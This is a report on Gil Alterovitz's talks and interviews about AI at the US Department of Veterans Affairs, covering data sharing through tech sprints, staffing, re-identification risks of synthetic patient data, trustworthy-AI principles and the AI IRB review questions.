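# Gil Alterovitz's interviews and talks on AI in US veterans' health care, 2019 to 2023

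## Who is Gil Alterovitz, and where did he speak about AI?

Gil Alterovitz is a researcher in biomedical informatics, the use of computing to organize and analyze medical and biological data. In July 2019 he became the first director of artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs health care and benefits for veterans. Later that year VA set up a National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII) and put him in charge. Over the next four years he explained the department's AI plans to trade reporters, podcast hosts, conference audiences and federal advisory committees.

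### VA and its records

VA's hospitals and clinics belong to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the largest integrated health care system in the United States. Alterovitz (2023) described its size in *Precision Oncology in Veterans Affairs Medical Centers*, a set of slides for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. He counted 9.1 million patients, 120,000 clinicians and more than 1,200 medical facilities. He also reported that VA had 10 billion medical images and 800,000 genetic samples. Many of those samples come from the Million Veteran Program, which the Department of Veterans Affairs described in 2019 as the world's biggest collection of genomic data with links to health care information.

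Most medical AI learns from examples. Developers give a program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it can predict the outcomes of new cases. Rare diseases and small differences between patients show up only in very large collections of records, which is one reason VA interests researchers. The links between records matter as much as their number, because a genetic sample does little to predict illness unless researchers can also see which illnesses the donor later developed. VA holds both kinds of record. Alterovitz made the point more loosely when he took the job, telling VA's own writers that "optimal AI" needs "a lot of deep knowledge". Nextgov's *VA Appoints First-Ever Artificial Intelligence Director* (2019) repeated the remark for readers outside the department.

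Another of VA's arguments for itself was that nearly three-quarters of US doctors do some of their training there. The figure comes from the department's launch text for the institute, which survives in GovForum's *VA launches National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*. Doctors who learn to use a tool at VA may go on to use it, or ask for it, elsewhere. VA did not say this, but it would help explain why the department expected its AI research to benefit "the population at large".

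Veterans differ from that population, however, as Alterovitz acknowledged at an event in August 2019, within weeks of his appointment. He pointed out that VA's patients are overwhelmingly male, which makes their records a poor basis for studying ovarian cancer, for instance. They also have more traumatic brain injury and post-traumatic stress disorder than other Americans. "Any data will have biases," he said, adding that one had to "gauge it in proper ways". *VA Focuses on New AI Initiatives*, GovCIO Media & Research's account of the event, ends there without explaining how VA would do this.

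### Career

Alterovitz trained as an engineer, with degrees from MIT and Carnegie Mellon, according to a VA article reprinted in GovForum's *VA appoints Dr. Gil Alterovitz as inaugural artificial intelligence (AI) Director*. He then joined the faculty of Harvard Medical School and the Computational Health Informatics Program at Boston Children's Hospital, where he worked on ways to combine clinical, pharmaceutical and genetic data. He sat on the Obama administration's Precision Medicine Task Force and, as ExecutiveGov's *Harvard Medical School Professor Gil Alterovitz Named VA's First AI Director* also noted, co-chaired the clinical genomics group of HL7 International, which writes standards for exchanging health records. In 2017 he became a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a limited-term federal role for outside specialists. As a fellow, he led a 2018 sprint at the Department of Health and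 Human Services that, MeriTalk reported, helped the department create apps and other digital tools from open government data. He was also a core writer of the White House's national strategic plan for AI research and development, which the administration updated in 2019. VA announced his appointment as its first AI director on July 10, 2019, and placed the new post in its Office of Research and Development, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA appoints 1st director of AI, plans to expand AI research*.

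His later titles are easy to confuse. In slides for a federal committee on health statistics in July 2023, Alterovitz (2023) listed himself as director of NAII and "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, VA". In February 2024, Charles Worthington, VA's chief technology officer, appeared before a House subcommittee with that department-wide title. *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*, from GovCIO Media & Research, reported that this was the first public mention of him in the role. By April 2024, the title page of *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)* (Alterovitz, 2024) listed Alterovitz as chief AI officer of VHA only. From then on, the two jobs were clearly separate, with Worthington responsible for the whole department and Alterovitz for its health system.

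### The National Artificial Intelligence Institute

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) announced NAII in late 2019 as a joint venture of the Office of Research and Development, where Alterovitz already worked, and the Secretary's Center for Strategic Partnerships, which arranges VA's work with outside organizations. VA said the institute would design and carry out large AI research projects, contribute to national strategy, and take advice from other agencies, companies, nonprofits and universities on which research would matter most to veterans.

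Alterovitz's account of why VA needed an institute helps explain the pairing of a research office with a partnerships office. He spoke to Susan Sharer, president of the trade publication FedHealthIT, in an interview that now appears as GovForum's *A Look at the new National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)*. He said outside companies had long worked on AI for health care but had struggled to get the data they needed. His solution was to build expertise inside VA, so that staff who understood both AI and the records could pick out smaller subsets of data to share with partners while keeping the rest private and secure. One use for those subsets was the AI Tech Sprints, competitions of about three months in which outside teams build AI tools for a set problem.

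He also described a group of "flagship pilot projects", which he identified by research field, not by name. They would cover deep learning, in which programs with many layers of simple calculating units find patterns in raw data, and explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output that a person can follow. Another field was privacy-preserving AI, which would let researchers learn from records without exposing them. Alterovitz described one possible version, in which people see a system's conclusions but never the underlying data, and conceded that such methods were still slow. The other two fields were trustworthy AI and "multiscale" analysis, which combines data from different levels of biology, from genes up to whole patients. The list was a reasonable research agenda for its time but a thin plan, because the interview contains no budget, timetable or target for judging the projects.

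Alterovitz wanted to apply AI first where clinicians must quickly combine a lot of information from more sources than one person can remember and process. A computer could then summarize the material, or explain its interpretation, in a form that is easier to take in. He gave suicide risk as an example of an existing priority.

When Alterovitz arrived, VA was already using AI to shorten waits for appointments and to scan medical records for veterans at high risk of suicide, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA Names First Director of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Nextgov reported that one of his early tasks was to take stock of AI projects across the department. In the FedHealthIT interview, he said he wanted NAII to be an "affiliation hub" that would help such efforts grow and draw attention to the successful ones. This coordinating role was modest compared with how he presented NAII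 by 2023, as an aspiring "premier global institute" whose work included policy and implementation as well as research. He listed priorities that included building a community of AI specialists across VA, removing barriers between research and everyday use, and adopting a "maturity model", a scale for judging how ready an organization is to use AI.

### Where he spoke

Most of his remarks reached the public through a few outlets that cover federal technology, largely for officials and the companies that sell to them. Nextgov and MeriTalk covered his appointment in July 2019. GovernmentCIO, since renamed GovCIO Media & Research, reported on his appearance at a Nextgov "Tech Talk" on August 20 of that year. FedScoop covered the institute from its launch in December 2019 to April 2023, when it reported on VA's AI review bodies.

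From 2020 to 2023, FedScoop's headlines moved from building AI toward controlling it. In 2020 they covered a Tech Sprint and ready-made "to-go" AI modules that VA could add to different systems. In 2021 they covered a catalog of the department's AI uses and a pilot system for finding staff with AI skills. Checklists for trustworthy AI followed in July 2022, and the review and oversight bodies in the spring of 2023. It is harder to tell whether Alterovitz's own priorities changed in the same way, since reporters also choose their stories.

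He also spoke at live events, including those of ATARC, ACT-IAC and AFCEA, associations that bring government officials together with technology companies. FedScoop interviewed him in March 2023 at ITModTalks, a trade-press event, and had him on its *Daily Scoop* podcast nine days later. His other podcast interviews include AI Today's *AI and Healthcare, Interview with Gil Alterovitz*, from when NAII was new, and GovCIO Media & Research's *An Inside Look at VA's National AI Network*, a 23-minute interview about the institute's network of local AI centers.

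Alterovitz spoke to academic and official audiences less often, but those talks are better documented. He prepared a short slide deck, *Collaborative AI Research and Development in Government* (Alterovitz, 2019), on how to make government data usable for AI, for a policy event at Indiana University on September 26, 2019. He presented to the National Academies on March 6, 2023, and to the committee on health statistics on July 20. On April 11, 2024, he spoke to the federal advisory committee on health information technology about trustworthy AI and safety. Sched, a site that hosts conference programs, also lists him as a speaker at a health-AI conference that year.

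### What the record can support

At least five trade outlets covered Alterovitz's appointment in July 2019, but all of them relied on the same VA announcement or on the article on VA's website. Their agreement about his plans therefore doesn't independently confirm what VA said.

The reports are also short. GovernmentCIO's account of the August 2019 talk contains five direct quotations, most of them a single sentence. The rest is paraphrase, and in one place the reporter infers what VA's outlook "appears" to be. Readers can rely on the quotations, but they can rely on the paraphrases only for the general meaning. The paraphrases may change the strength of a claim or leave out any qualifications Alterovitz made, which matter a good deal in a talk about medical AI.

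Some of the coverage is closer to publicity. GovCIO Media & Research marks its podcast episode on the AI network as sponsored. FedScoop's *Dr. Gil Alterovitz*, a profile for its 2023 leadership awards, calls him a "best-selling author". This may be based on the biography attached to his FedHealthIT interview, which claims that one of his books had topped an Amazon category for new bioinformatics titles. In 2025, GovCIO Media & Research's *VHA's AI Chief Led NIH's New AI RFI* made a larger overstatement, crediting him with leading "key efforts like the 2022 AI Bill of Rights". The White House published that document. VA staff contributed to it, but Alterovitz's own slides from July 2023 list it among the outside frameworks with which NAII had aligned its work.

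The podcasts' published descriptions list topics, such as the benefits of AI for veterans, but not Alterovitz's answers, so they are not evidence of what he said about those topics.

His slides are the closest thing to a first-hand record, and they give his figures and definitions in VA's own wording. But they are notes for a speech, often with only a few words to a line, and he marked the Indiana slides "Draft". Together, the slides and press reports are good evidence of what VA planned and how a senior official chose to present it. They are much weaker evidence that any of the tools worked, because Alterovitz was describing programs he ran or promoted, and almost none of the reports quote anyone who disagreed with him.

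### His position since

Alterovitz was still director of NAII when he gave his talk on trustworthy AI on April 11, 2024, according to his slides. Evan Carey, a biostatistician who had been deputy director of the institute's AI Network, became acting director later that year. Carey's official biography, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Evan Carey, PhD* (2025), gives the year but not the month, and the exact date is not public. He was still acting director at a House subcommittee hearing on September 15, 2025, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

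The institute has also moved from research to VHA's Digital Health Office, and six years after its founding it is still a small advisory team. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's independent watchdog, reported that an "informal collaboration" between NAII's acting director and VA's chief AI officer was driving the department's AI work in health care. Worthington, the chief AI officer, announced in March that he was leaving (Nextgov, *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure*, 2026). In June the inspectors reported that VHA offices developing or buying AI could consult NAII but did not need its formal approval (VA Office of Inspector General, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026).

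Alterovitz spent three months as the first chief AI officer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. He led work there on a request, released on June 3, 2025, for public ideas about the agency's AI strategy. By the time GovCIO Media & Research reported on the request, he had returned to VHA as chief AI officer to support what his LinkedIn profile called a "special project". That is his last documented post, and it is unclear whether he still holds it in late 2026.

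## What did he say VA lacked in data and trained staff?

VA had one of the country's largest collections of patient records, but Alterovitz warned that much of the data was not ready for AI. "A lot of the data we have wasn't originally designed for AI," he told a conference early in his time as director, according to GovCIO's *VA Looking to Expand Usage of Artificial Intelligence Data*. He also struggled to find and keep people who knew how to use the data.

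### Making data ready for AI

Part of the trouble was what he called "secondary uses", where an organization collects data for one reason and later wants it for another. For example, a doctor may order a blood test to check one patient's kidneys, and a researcher may later want the result to train a program that predicts kidney failure. Doctors order such tests mainly for patients who already worry them, so the training data will include too few healthy people. Using the result this way also raises a question of consent, because the patient agreed only to the test. Alterovitz proposed ways to make data more useful, but GovCIO's account contains no rule from him on when VA should ask patients again.

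He suggested releasing related data sets together, as an "ecosystem", and gave the example of a patient searching for a clinical trial. Besides a list of trials, a useful search needs the patient's diagnosis and age, to compare with each trial's entry rules, and the trial's location, since few sick people can travel across the country for treatment. The patient's physician needs the same information to judge whether a match makes sense.

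Alterovitz had already tried this in the federal health sprint that he co-led in 2018. *Deep Dive* (2019), an article on a government website, describes three linked data sets that the National Cancer Institute supplied. The first held trial entry rules rewritten as computer code. The second held 100 patient records, which the institute based on callers to its information line and filled out with artificial data. For the third, cancer professionals matched 30 patients against 50 trials. Developers could use the first two sets to write a matching program, then check its answers against the professionals' matches.

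Alterovitz also wanted to combine structured data, such as ages, test results and diagnosis codes, with free text such as doctors' notes. He said several studies had found that the two together predicted illness better than either alone. GovCIO's report doesn't name the studies, but the idea is plausible because a code can show that a patient has diabetes, while the fact that he has stopped taking his insulin may be recorded only in the notes. Free text is harder to share safely, though, because names or family details can appear anywhere in it.

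### Two routes to a partnership

Even when VA had good data, getting it to outside developers was hard. In February 2020, MeriTalk reported that Alterovitz had complained about the difficulty of both reaching agreements to export identifiable data and bringing outside software into VA. At the same meeting, NAII's founder, Nevin Taylor, compared AI without data to "driving a car without gas".

Alterovitz had set out a way around this in his slides for the September 2019 event at Indiana University. On the traditional route, a company starts with no data, negotiates a research agreement or contract with the agency, receives a large data set, and only then learns whether its idea works. A further contract may follow. He titled one slide "Blind Date and Marriage?" and noted under it that the partners had high expectations but no prior knowledge of each other.

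His alternative starts with a small data set in the same format as the full one. Teams spend about 90 days building tools with it, then refine the tools and the problem they want to solve. Neither side owes the other anything if the sprint fails. If VA and a team still want to work together, they negotiate access to the full data. The tool should run on it without being rebuilt because the format is the same.

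VA tested this approach as the AI-able Data Ecosystem Pilot. In GovCIO's *Advancing AI Through Collaborative Sprints at VA*, Alterovitz said the idea was to hand out "little bits of data, just enough that they can build tools". VA wrote new data policies for the sprints and tried out a standard data use agreement. Alterovitz also proposed two forms of public recognition, "Data's Choice" for data that industry could readily use and "AI's Choice" for tools that others could reuse.

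The sprint route can discard bad ideas with little effort, but a small data set can show that a tool runs without showing that it is accurate. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a sample of 500 records will probably contain no cases. Alterovitz addressed part of this problem in his slides, where he wanted agencies to release data in stages for training and testing, with a neutral "honest broker" to help with the tests. For rare conditions, however, the test that matters most to patients has to wait until VA releases the full data in the last stage.

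### What the sprints produced

The best-documented AI Tech Sprint ran in 2020 and 2021. More than 61 teams signed up, according to VA's own sprint page, which put the increase over the previous sprint at 400%. That implies only about a dozen teams the first time. In its announcement of the results, VA counted 44 teams from industry and universities as participants. It divided $100,000 among six winners:

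| Winner | Prize | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Behavidence | $50,000 | Phone app that monitors activity and flags veterans at higher risk of suicide |
| SoKat Consulting | $25,000 | Chatbot that helps veterans understand their medical records |
| General Dynamics IT | $10,000 | Program that classifies skin lesions and checks whether a photo is good enough for diagnosis |
| JumpStartCSR | $5,000 | App that works alongside physical therapy |
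| HIVE Lab, George Washington University | $5,000 | App that tailors treatment for conditions such as diabetes to gut bacteria |
| Ouva | $5,000 | Platform for monitoring patients in isolation |

VA said it would evaluate the best ideas further, possibly try them at pilot sites, and then introduce them nationwide. That August, Alterovitz said many of the winners could now use production-level data, meaning data from VA's working systems, according to FedScoop's *VA piloting system to find and manage AI talent*. This was progress, given how hard he had found it to arrange access. But neither VA's announcement nor FedScoop's article gives an accuracy figure for any of the six tools or names a hospital that had adopted one.

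For the 2019 sprint, three high school students built a Clinical Trial Selector, which pulls a patient's conditions from VA or Medicare records and lists relevant trials, much as in Alterovitz's example. It won an honorable mention and later gained access to production data. In Healthcare IT News' *Meet the students trying to simplify clinical trial recruitment for veterans*, Alterovitz said more than 9 million veterans could use it, which was the number eligible rather than the number of users. The app was live, but the students were still looking for an organization to host it permanently and pay for its growth.

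### Can synthetic or altered records identify a patient?

Alterovitz offered two ways to share records without revealing patients' identities. One was synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to match the statistics of the real ones. He said the data set "can't be identified" because each record is new. The other was to alter real records until they were "maybe 20% different". He said VA could then show that it was "statistically not possible to identify that given patient with confidence".

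That claim is too strong, especially for altered records. A file of 1,000 veterans might include one woman of 34 with a rare genetic disease, while everyone else is at least 55. If VA changed every age by up to 20% in either direction, hers would fall between 27 and 41, but nobody else's could fall below 44. Anyone who knew roughly how old she is could pick out her row and read her diagnosis. A man of 70 could appear as anything from 56 to 84 and would be hard to tell from hundreds of others. A diagnosis can't be changed by 20%, so VA would have to leave it alone or replace it with a false one.

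Altering the numbers also damages the data. A systolic blood pressure of 150, lowered by 20%, becomes an unremarkable 120. *Sharing data from clinical trials* warns that such changes can move a patient's reading across the threshold for treatment, and that people could still find their own records by looking for the closest match.

Synthetic data can have the same weakness. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital patient with a rare genetic condition who is unusually young and comes from a small region. That combination may appear only once in the synthetic file too, and someone who knows the patient could use it to infer other details.

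How much a synthetic record reveals depends heavily on how the program makes it. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, tested three methods that build each new record from a real patient's close neighbors in the data. They then tried to trace each synthetic record back to the patient it started from:

| Method | Breast tumor data, 449 patients | HIV data, 2,139 patients |
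|---|---|---|
| Random guess | about 0.2% | about 0.05% |
| Simulant | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Avatar | 10.2% | 29.2% |
| SMOTE | 47.5% | 53.8% |

These rates overstate the everyday danger because the attacker in this test already had all the original data. The researchers treat it as a benchmark, not a realistic attack. In another test, the attacker didn't have that data and tried only to tell whether a given person's record was in it. Against SMOTE and Avatar, this attack found roughly five to seven times as many of those people as guessing would, at the same rate of false alarms. Identifying someone in the HIV data this way can still harm them, because it reveals that they have HIV.

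In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compared editing real records with generating new ones. Their attacker knew everything about a person except whether that person's income was high or low, and used the released data to guess. If a release reveals only general patterns, the attacker should do equally well on people who were in the original data and people who were not. With most of the synthetic data generators, the attacker did roughly equally well on both groups, with a gap of at most 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was 13 points for rank swapping, which exchanges values between real records and is the closest of their methods to Alterovitz's 20% idea. It was about as large for one type of generator, a diffusion model, where the risk fell mostly on people with unusual records.

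Some evidence also supports Alterovitz. In *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research*, simulated attacks on synthetic patient records had average success rates of 0.4% to 5%. But a low average can hide a few people at high risk. *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2020) found nearly perfect protection for randomly chosen records, while some unusual ones remained highly vulnerable. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) recovered 78% to 100% of the unusual records behind synthetic data, even though the data had passed common commercial privacy tests. Their attacker could query the generator and the tests repeatedly, which someone who only downloads a file cannot do.

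The best available safeguard is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output. Golob and colleagues found no clear sign that synthetic data generators using it exposed individuals, but the random noise that protects people can also make the data less useful. VA gave sprint teams synthetic data, but its sprint page doesn't explain how VA made the data or whether it used differential privacy.

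Synthetic data also can't prove that a tool works on real patients. The FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, later ran a contest with VHA and another agency. Entrants used artificial health records to build models that predict heart failure outcomes, and the judges sensibly ranked the models on real-world data.

### The shortage of women in the data

Privacy is hardest to protect for patients who are unusual in VA's records, including young women. A program can also learn the least about these patients from VA's data. Alterovitz's August 2019 warning about VA's mostly male data applies to synthetic copies too, because a generator that faithfully reproduces VA's statistics will reproduce the shortage of women.

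One basic way to measure such a bias is to calculate accuracy separately for each group. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of men and 70% of women, and VA tests it on 900 men and 100 women. Its overall accuracy of 92.5% looks fine but hides a serious failure among women. Separate figures would show it, although a result from 100 women is much less certain than one from 900 men. More data on women would help, but deleting unusual records to protect privacy would make the problem worse.

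### Finding and training staff

In that August 2019 talk, Alterovitz said VA needed its own AI experts to work alongside doctors, designers and application developers. He recruited mainly through the Big Data Scientist Training Enhancement Program, which brings in outside academics and technical experts. He described access to VA's data as one of the program's attractions, according to GovCIO Media & Research.

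VA needed such attractions because it was competing with industry on pay. Six months later he told the February 2020 meeting that finding, attracting and retaining AI talent were all "quite hard", and listed salaries among the reasons. The institute also had to bring together people from parts of VA that Congress funds separately.

By May 2021 he was presenting staffing as a safety issue. MeriTalk reported his argument that people with AI expertise are needed to tell whether a system is trustworthy "under the hood". He wanted them to help buy, verify, monitor and audit AI as well as build it. This is one of his more convincing points, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has to rely on the seller's accuracy figures unless someone on its staff can test the tool on local patients, and retest it when those patients or the software change.

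VA then needed a way to identify people with AI expertise. Few people major in AI, Alterovitz told a conference that August, and someone with a computer science degree might know nothing about it. "So how do you know if someone has the knowledge to do that?" he asked. His answer was the Talent, Education and Assessment Management System (TEAMS), which VA was piloting with more than 30 agencies and outside organizations, FedScoop reported. VA had started with researchers and soon moved on to clinicians such as pharmacists.

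TEAMS relied on an adaptive test, in which each answer helps determine the next question. The test would find and measure the gaps in an employee's knowledge. Managers could then decide whether to train that person or hire someone else, and the system would assemble a personal course from short lessons. Hoag (2021) described the project in *Interagency “TEAMS” Effort to Tackle Federal Talent Management Challenges* for the Naval Postgraduate School, which was helping to build it. In September 2021, a month after FedScoop called it a pilot, the school's developers were still working out the system's requirements and waiting for their first funding.

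In February 2022 Alterovitz said VA was trying out a job description for data scientists that focused on skills instead of only on degrees, MeriTalk reported. VA had also advised the government's personnel office on a new data science job category for all agencies. In June he launched AI@VA University, a free online library for every VA employee, with courses and other material from places such as LinkedIn Learning, Coursera and VA's existing training system. It had beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, and its topics ranged from AI ethics and nursing to medical imaging, Alterovitz wrote in *From the Director's Desk*.

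There is little evidence of what employees learned. Work on adaptive testing continued under the name ASPIRE, with a 2022 Tech Sprint to speed it up. Several agencies tested the system, but the Naval Postgraduate School's *Research* page on ASPIRE gives no results for learners and lists the system's effectiveness as a teaching tool among the questions still to study. In 2025, VA was still reporting difficulty hiring and developing AI staff, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

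### Data and staff in VA's 2025 strategy

VA described both shortages in its AI strategy of October 2025. It had "a small number of AI experts" among more than 400,000 employees, according to VA's *Building the Future* (2025), and its training included only a few recorded courses. The chief AI officer's team planned an "AI Corps" of at least 10 experts, and other specialists would work in NAII, regional networks and program offices. VA also planned a general course on generative AI, which produces text or images on request, and aimed to offer it to all employees who work on computers. The strategy does not mention TEAMS or AI@VA University.

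Alterovitz's sprints were meant to get small amounts of data to outsiders, whereas the 2025 plan focuses on VA's own data scientists and engineers. VA aimed to give them access to its data platforms in less than a week and to put 10 more AI uses into production on those platforms in fiscal year 2026. It also planned to name someone responsible for every data source that feeds an AI tool.

Alterovitz's 2019 slides had proposed designing data formats to get the most out of AI. VA now planned to learn from early uses of AI which standards it needed, because the technology was changing quickly. It also planned to buy general-purpose AI tools by default when they met its needs, which strengthens his 2021 argument for having staff who can judge a purchase.

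## What did he mean by trustworthy AI, and how was it to be checked?

Alterovitz explained what he meant by trustworthy AI on August 12, 2021, at an online seminar GovLoop held for government staff. GovLoop's event page, *AI and Ethics*, gives the day but not the year, which comes from a news report on the talk dated August 13, 2021 (FedHealthIT, 2021). VA had written its first AI strategy a month earlier, and NAII was working with the department's cybersecurity staff on a framework for judging whether AI was trustworthy.

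### Trustworthy and ethical AI

Alterovitz told the seminar that trustworthy AI is always ethical, but "not all ethical AI is always trustworthy AI". According to GovCIO's *VA’s Road to Trustworthy AI with Transparency, Standards*, he said that trustworthy AI also "removes potential biases and protects privacy".

The distinction is unclear. Most people would count fair treatment and respect for privacy as part of ethics, so a tool that fails on either isn't ethical. Alterovitz himself blurred the distinction in the same talk when he warned that flawed training data could lead to "biased or unethical outcomes", as quoted in MeriTalk's *VA Official Charts Progress on AI Trustworthy Framework*.

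His point makes more sense as a distinction between good intentions and good results. A team can have an honest purpose, obtain patients' consent and still build a tool that doesn't work. *From theory to practice*, a 2024 paper that Alterovitz co-wrote with Makridis, Mueller and others, cites a model that performed reliably in training but missed 67% of sepsis cases in a hospital. Its developers may have behaved well, but no doctor should have relied on it. On this reading, VA can't establish that a tool is trustworthy by reviewing the team's ethics alone, because someone also has to test whether the tool works.

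Alterovitz said a model could be correctly programmed and "everything can be transparent", yet flawed training data could still bias its results. The 2024 paper gives a well-known example, a program that gave Black patients lower priority for health services. Its developers had trained it to predict future health costs instead of health needs, and patients with less access to care tend to have lower costs. Publishing the code would not have fixed the bias, although it might have helped someone notice it.

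His claim that trustworthy AI "removes" bias goes too far. Two years earlier he had said that any data will have biases. The 2024 paper has a more careful standard, under which developers should eliminate bias where they can and manage and monitor the rest.

### Does understanding lead to trust, and trust to adoption?

Alterovitz most wanted to emphasize that AI should be "understandable". He argued that people will have more confidence in a model if they can see which data it uses and where its conclusions come from. They can also check that it isn't releasing data it should keep private.

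NAII didn't know how much explanation was enough. The VA National Artificial Intelligence Institute's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework RFI Responses* (2021) list this among the greatest challenges. NAII gave these responses a month after the talk to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was drafting federal guidance on AI risk. A team might stop when users are satisfied with an explanation, or only when it can't improve the explanation. Some models are much easier to explain than others. *Ethical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Makridis, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) contrasts simple decision trees, which a person can follow, with the many-layered networks used in deep learning. A doctor may also find an explanation convincing when the model is wrong.

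Alterovitz called trustworthy AI "one of the waystations" on the road to adoption. One reason it could matter for adoption is that doctors fear being sued. A doctor who follows a program's advice instead of standard treatment and harms a patient may be liable, however accurate the program usually is. Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) argue in *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* that doctors who can't see how a tool was built and tested may therefore ignore all its advice, good or bad.

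That is plausible for diagnostic tools, which doctors can easily ignore. But people also adopt tools because they are convenient, so adoption is a poor measure of whether AI deserves trust. In its October 2025 strategy, VA reported that it had given more than 100,000 employees access to its own chatbot, and that 71% of 75 veterans in a VA study had no fears about AI that writes up their appointments. Neither figure measures the tools' accuracy.

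### From nine principles to six

VA based its approach on an executive order of December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020), which set nine principles for AI in civilian federal agencies. VA's strategy of July 2021 adopted them and made trust in AI one of its four goals. When VA announced the strategy, Alterovitz spoke of "a balance between innovation, safety and trust" and gave staff training as one condition, according to GovCIO's *VA’s New AI Strategy Targets Ethics, Trust*.

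The most concrete idea in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) was a planned certification procedure to ensure that developers trained AI on samples representative of the people VA serves. VA would then track the percentage of its tools that met the criteria. This could have turned Alterovitz's definition into a test that a tool could pass or fail, but VA's 2024 compliance plan and 2025 strategy don't mention such a certificate.

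In July 2023 VA adopted its own framework, with six principles. Alterovitz (2023) presented it to the federal health statistics committee that month, and Denis McDonough, the secretary of veterans affairs, announced it publicly in September. To create it, NAII staff compared the order with other frameworks, including NIST's guidance and the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and grouped similar principles together. The 2024 paper shows how the two lists match, and applies VA's version to a chatbot that fields patients' questions before they talk to a clinician:

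| VA principle | Principles in the executive order | Example question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | Purposeful and performance-driven | Did its developers train it for patients' questions or for general use? |
| Effective and safe | Accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient | How does it compare with human support staff? |
| Secure and private | Safe, secure and resilient; lawful and respectful of the nation's values (privacy) | Who has access to the model, and where do patients' messages go? |
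| Fair and equitable | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values (civil rights) | How well does it work for each race, gender and income group? |
| Transparent and explainable | Understandable; transparent | Do patients know that AI was involved, and can they reach a person? |
| Accountable and monitored | Responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; accountable | Who tracks its performance? |

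VA gave fairness its own heading, an important change of emphasis from the order, which covers fairness only through civil rights, as part of a broader principle about obeying the law. VA also combined safety with effectiveness, because an inaccurate diagnostic tool can't be safe.

None of the six principles sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. The people who apply them have to decide what is good enough, so the result depends largely on who those people are and whether they can reject a system.

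### The planning checklist and the survey

In July 2022 Alterovitz presented a voluntary checklist for teams planning AI projects. Perez reported for MeriTalk that VA had surveyed experts in government, universities and companies about what makes AI trustworthy, and built the checklist from their answers. Alterovitz called the checklist "essentially an educational tool" that let VA consider ethics and security at the start of a project, not after someone had built the model.

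Starting early makes sense. NAII had warned NIST that methods for explaining a model's output often limit which kinds of model a team can choose. It also warned that attackers can contaminate training data, and that this is harder to repair once a model has learned from the data. But a voluntary checklist can't stop a project, and the teams that most need it may be the least likely to use it.

According to FedScoop, Alterovitz said, as evidence for the checklist, that a medical center that had it chose different software and data approaches from a center that didn't. This is weak evidence, because the centers may also have differed in staff, budget or patients, any of which could explain their choices, and different choices aren't necessarily better. A fairer test would give the checklist to 20 of 40 centers, picked at random, and compare how well the two groups' finished tools worked. At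 most, his example suggests that a checklist may influence decisions while they are still easy to change.

VA used a separate survey for projects that already existed. Unlike the checklist, the survey was backed by the executive order, which required agencies to list their AI uses, look for any that were inconsistent with the order, and produce plans to fix or retire them within 120 days of finishing the list. Agencies were then to "strive" to carry out each approved plan within 180 days, as far as their resources allowed. An existing tool could therefore pass, need changes or be retired, which is probably why VA's survey had three tracks.

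### The AI IRB

The order did not apply to research and development, although its principles were supposed to inform research that might lead to government use. Studies on human subjects, however, already needed approval from a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) before they could start. Many IRBs had nobody who understood AI, so NAII wrote a set of extra questions for them, which Alterovitz called the "AI IRB". He initiated the project and, with eight others, co-wrote the 2023 paper that published the questions.

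Researchers answer the questions when they propose a study. If they are developing an AI tool, they must explain how their data represent the people the tool is meant for, how they will limit bias, and how they will measure how well the tool works. They also describe how they will protect veterans' privacy during and after the study, and whether volunteers will learn about the AI when they give consent. A company that hopes to profit from veterans' data must explain what it will give back to veterans.

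The researchers must answer further questions when the tool's decisions will affect the volunteers. They must describe the risks, including how severe the effects could be, and classify the tool by whether it informs human decisions, drives decisions under human oversight, or acts without oversight.

There is no minimum standard that the answers must meet. Researchers could truthfully write that their data represent VA's mostly male patients, and a reviewer with no AI training might not think to ask how the tool performs for women. Still, an IRB uses the answers in deciding whether to approve a study, and a refusal can stop a project before it reaches patients.

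VA piloted the questions in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. According to the paper, they sped up reviews and helped reviewers judge risk, but it gives no review times and has no comparison group. Its evidence is mainly what reviewers said. In Kansas City, reviewers assessed seven AI studies, four of them with the extra questions. Vikas Singh, a neurologist who reviewed studies there, said the module had "helped us ask the right questions", and that reviewers had not previously looked at projects from an AI perspective. No researcher had objected to the questions. These results are encouraging, but NAII wrote the questions, ran the pilot and funded the paper.

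### What did the AI IRB catch?

Alterovitz gave the example of a company whose planned use of VA data proved unclear when the AI IRB reviewed it, FedScoop reported in 2023. This may be the lung cancer study that the paper describes in detail. The sponsor wanted to compare a blood test for tumor cells with the usual biopsy. Both the sponsor's name and the project's name included "AI", but the proposal didn't make clear whether the test involved machine learning or whether the sponsor would use veterans' scans to develop a new product.

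The board assumed that the study involved AI and sent the sponsor its questions. After several rounds of correspondence, it learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site and took it to another with a more detailed intake process, where the study eventually closed too.

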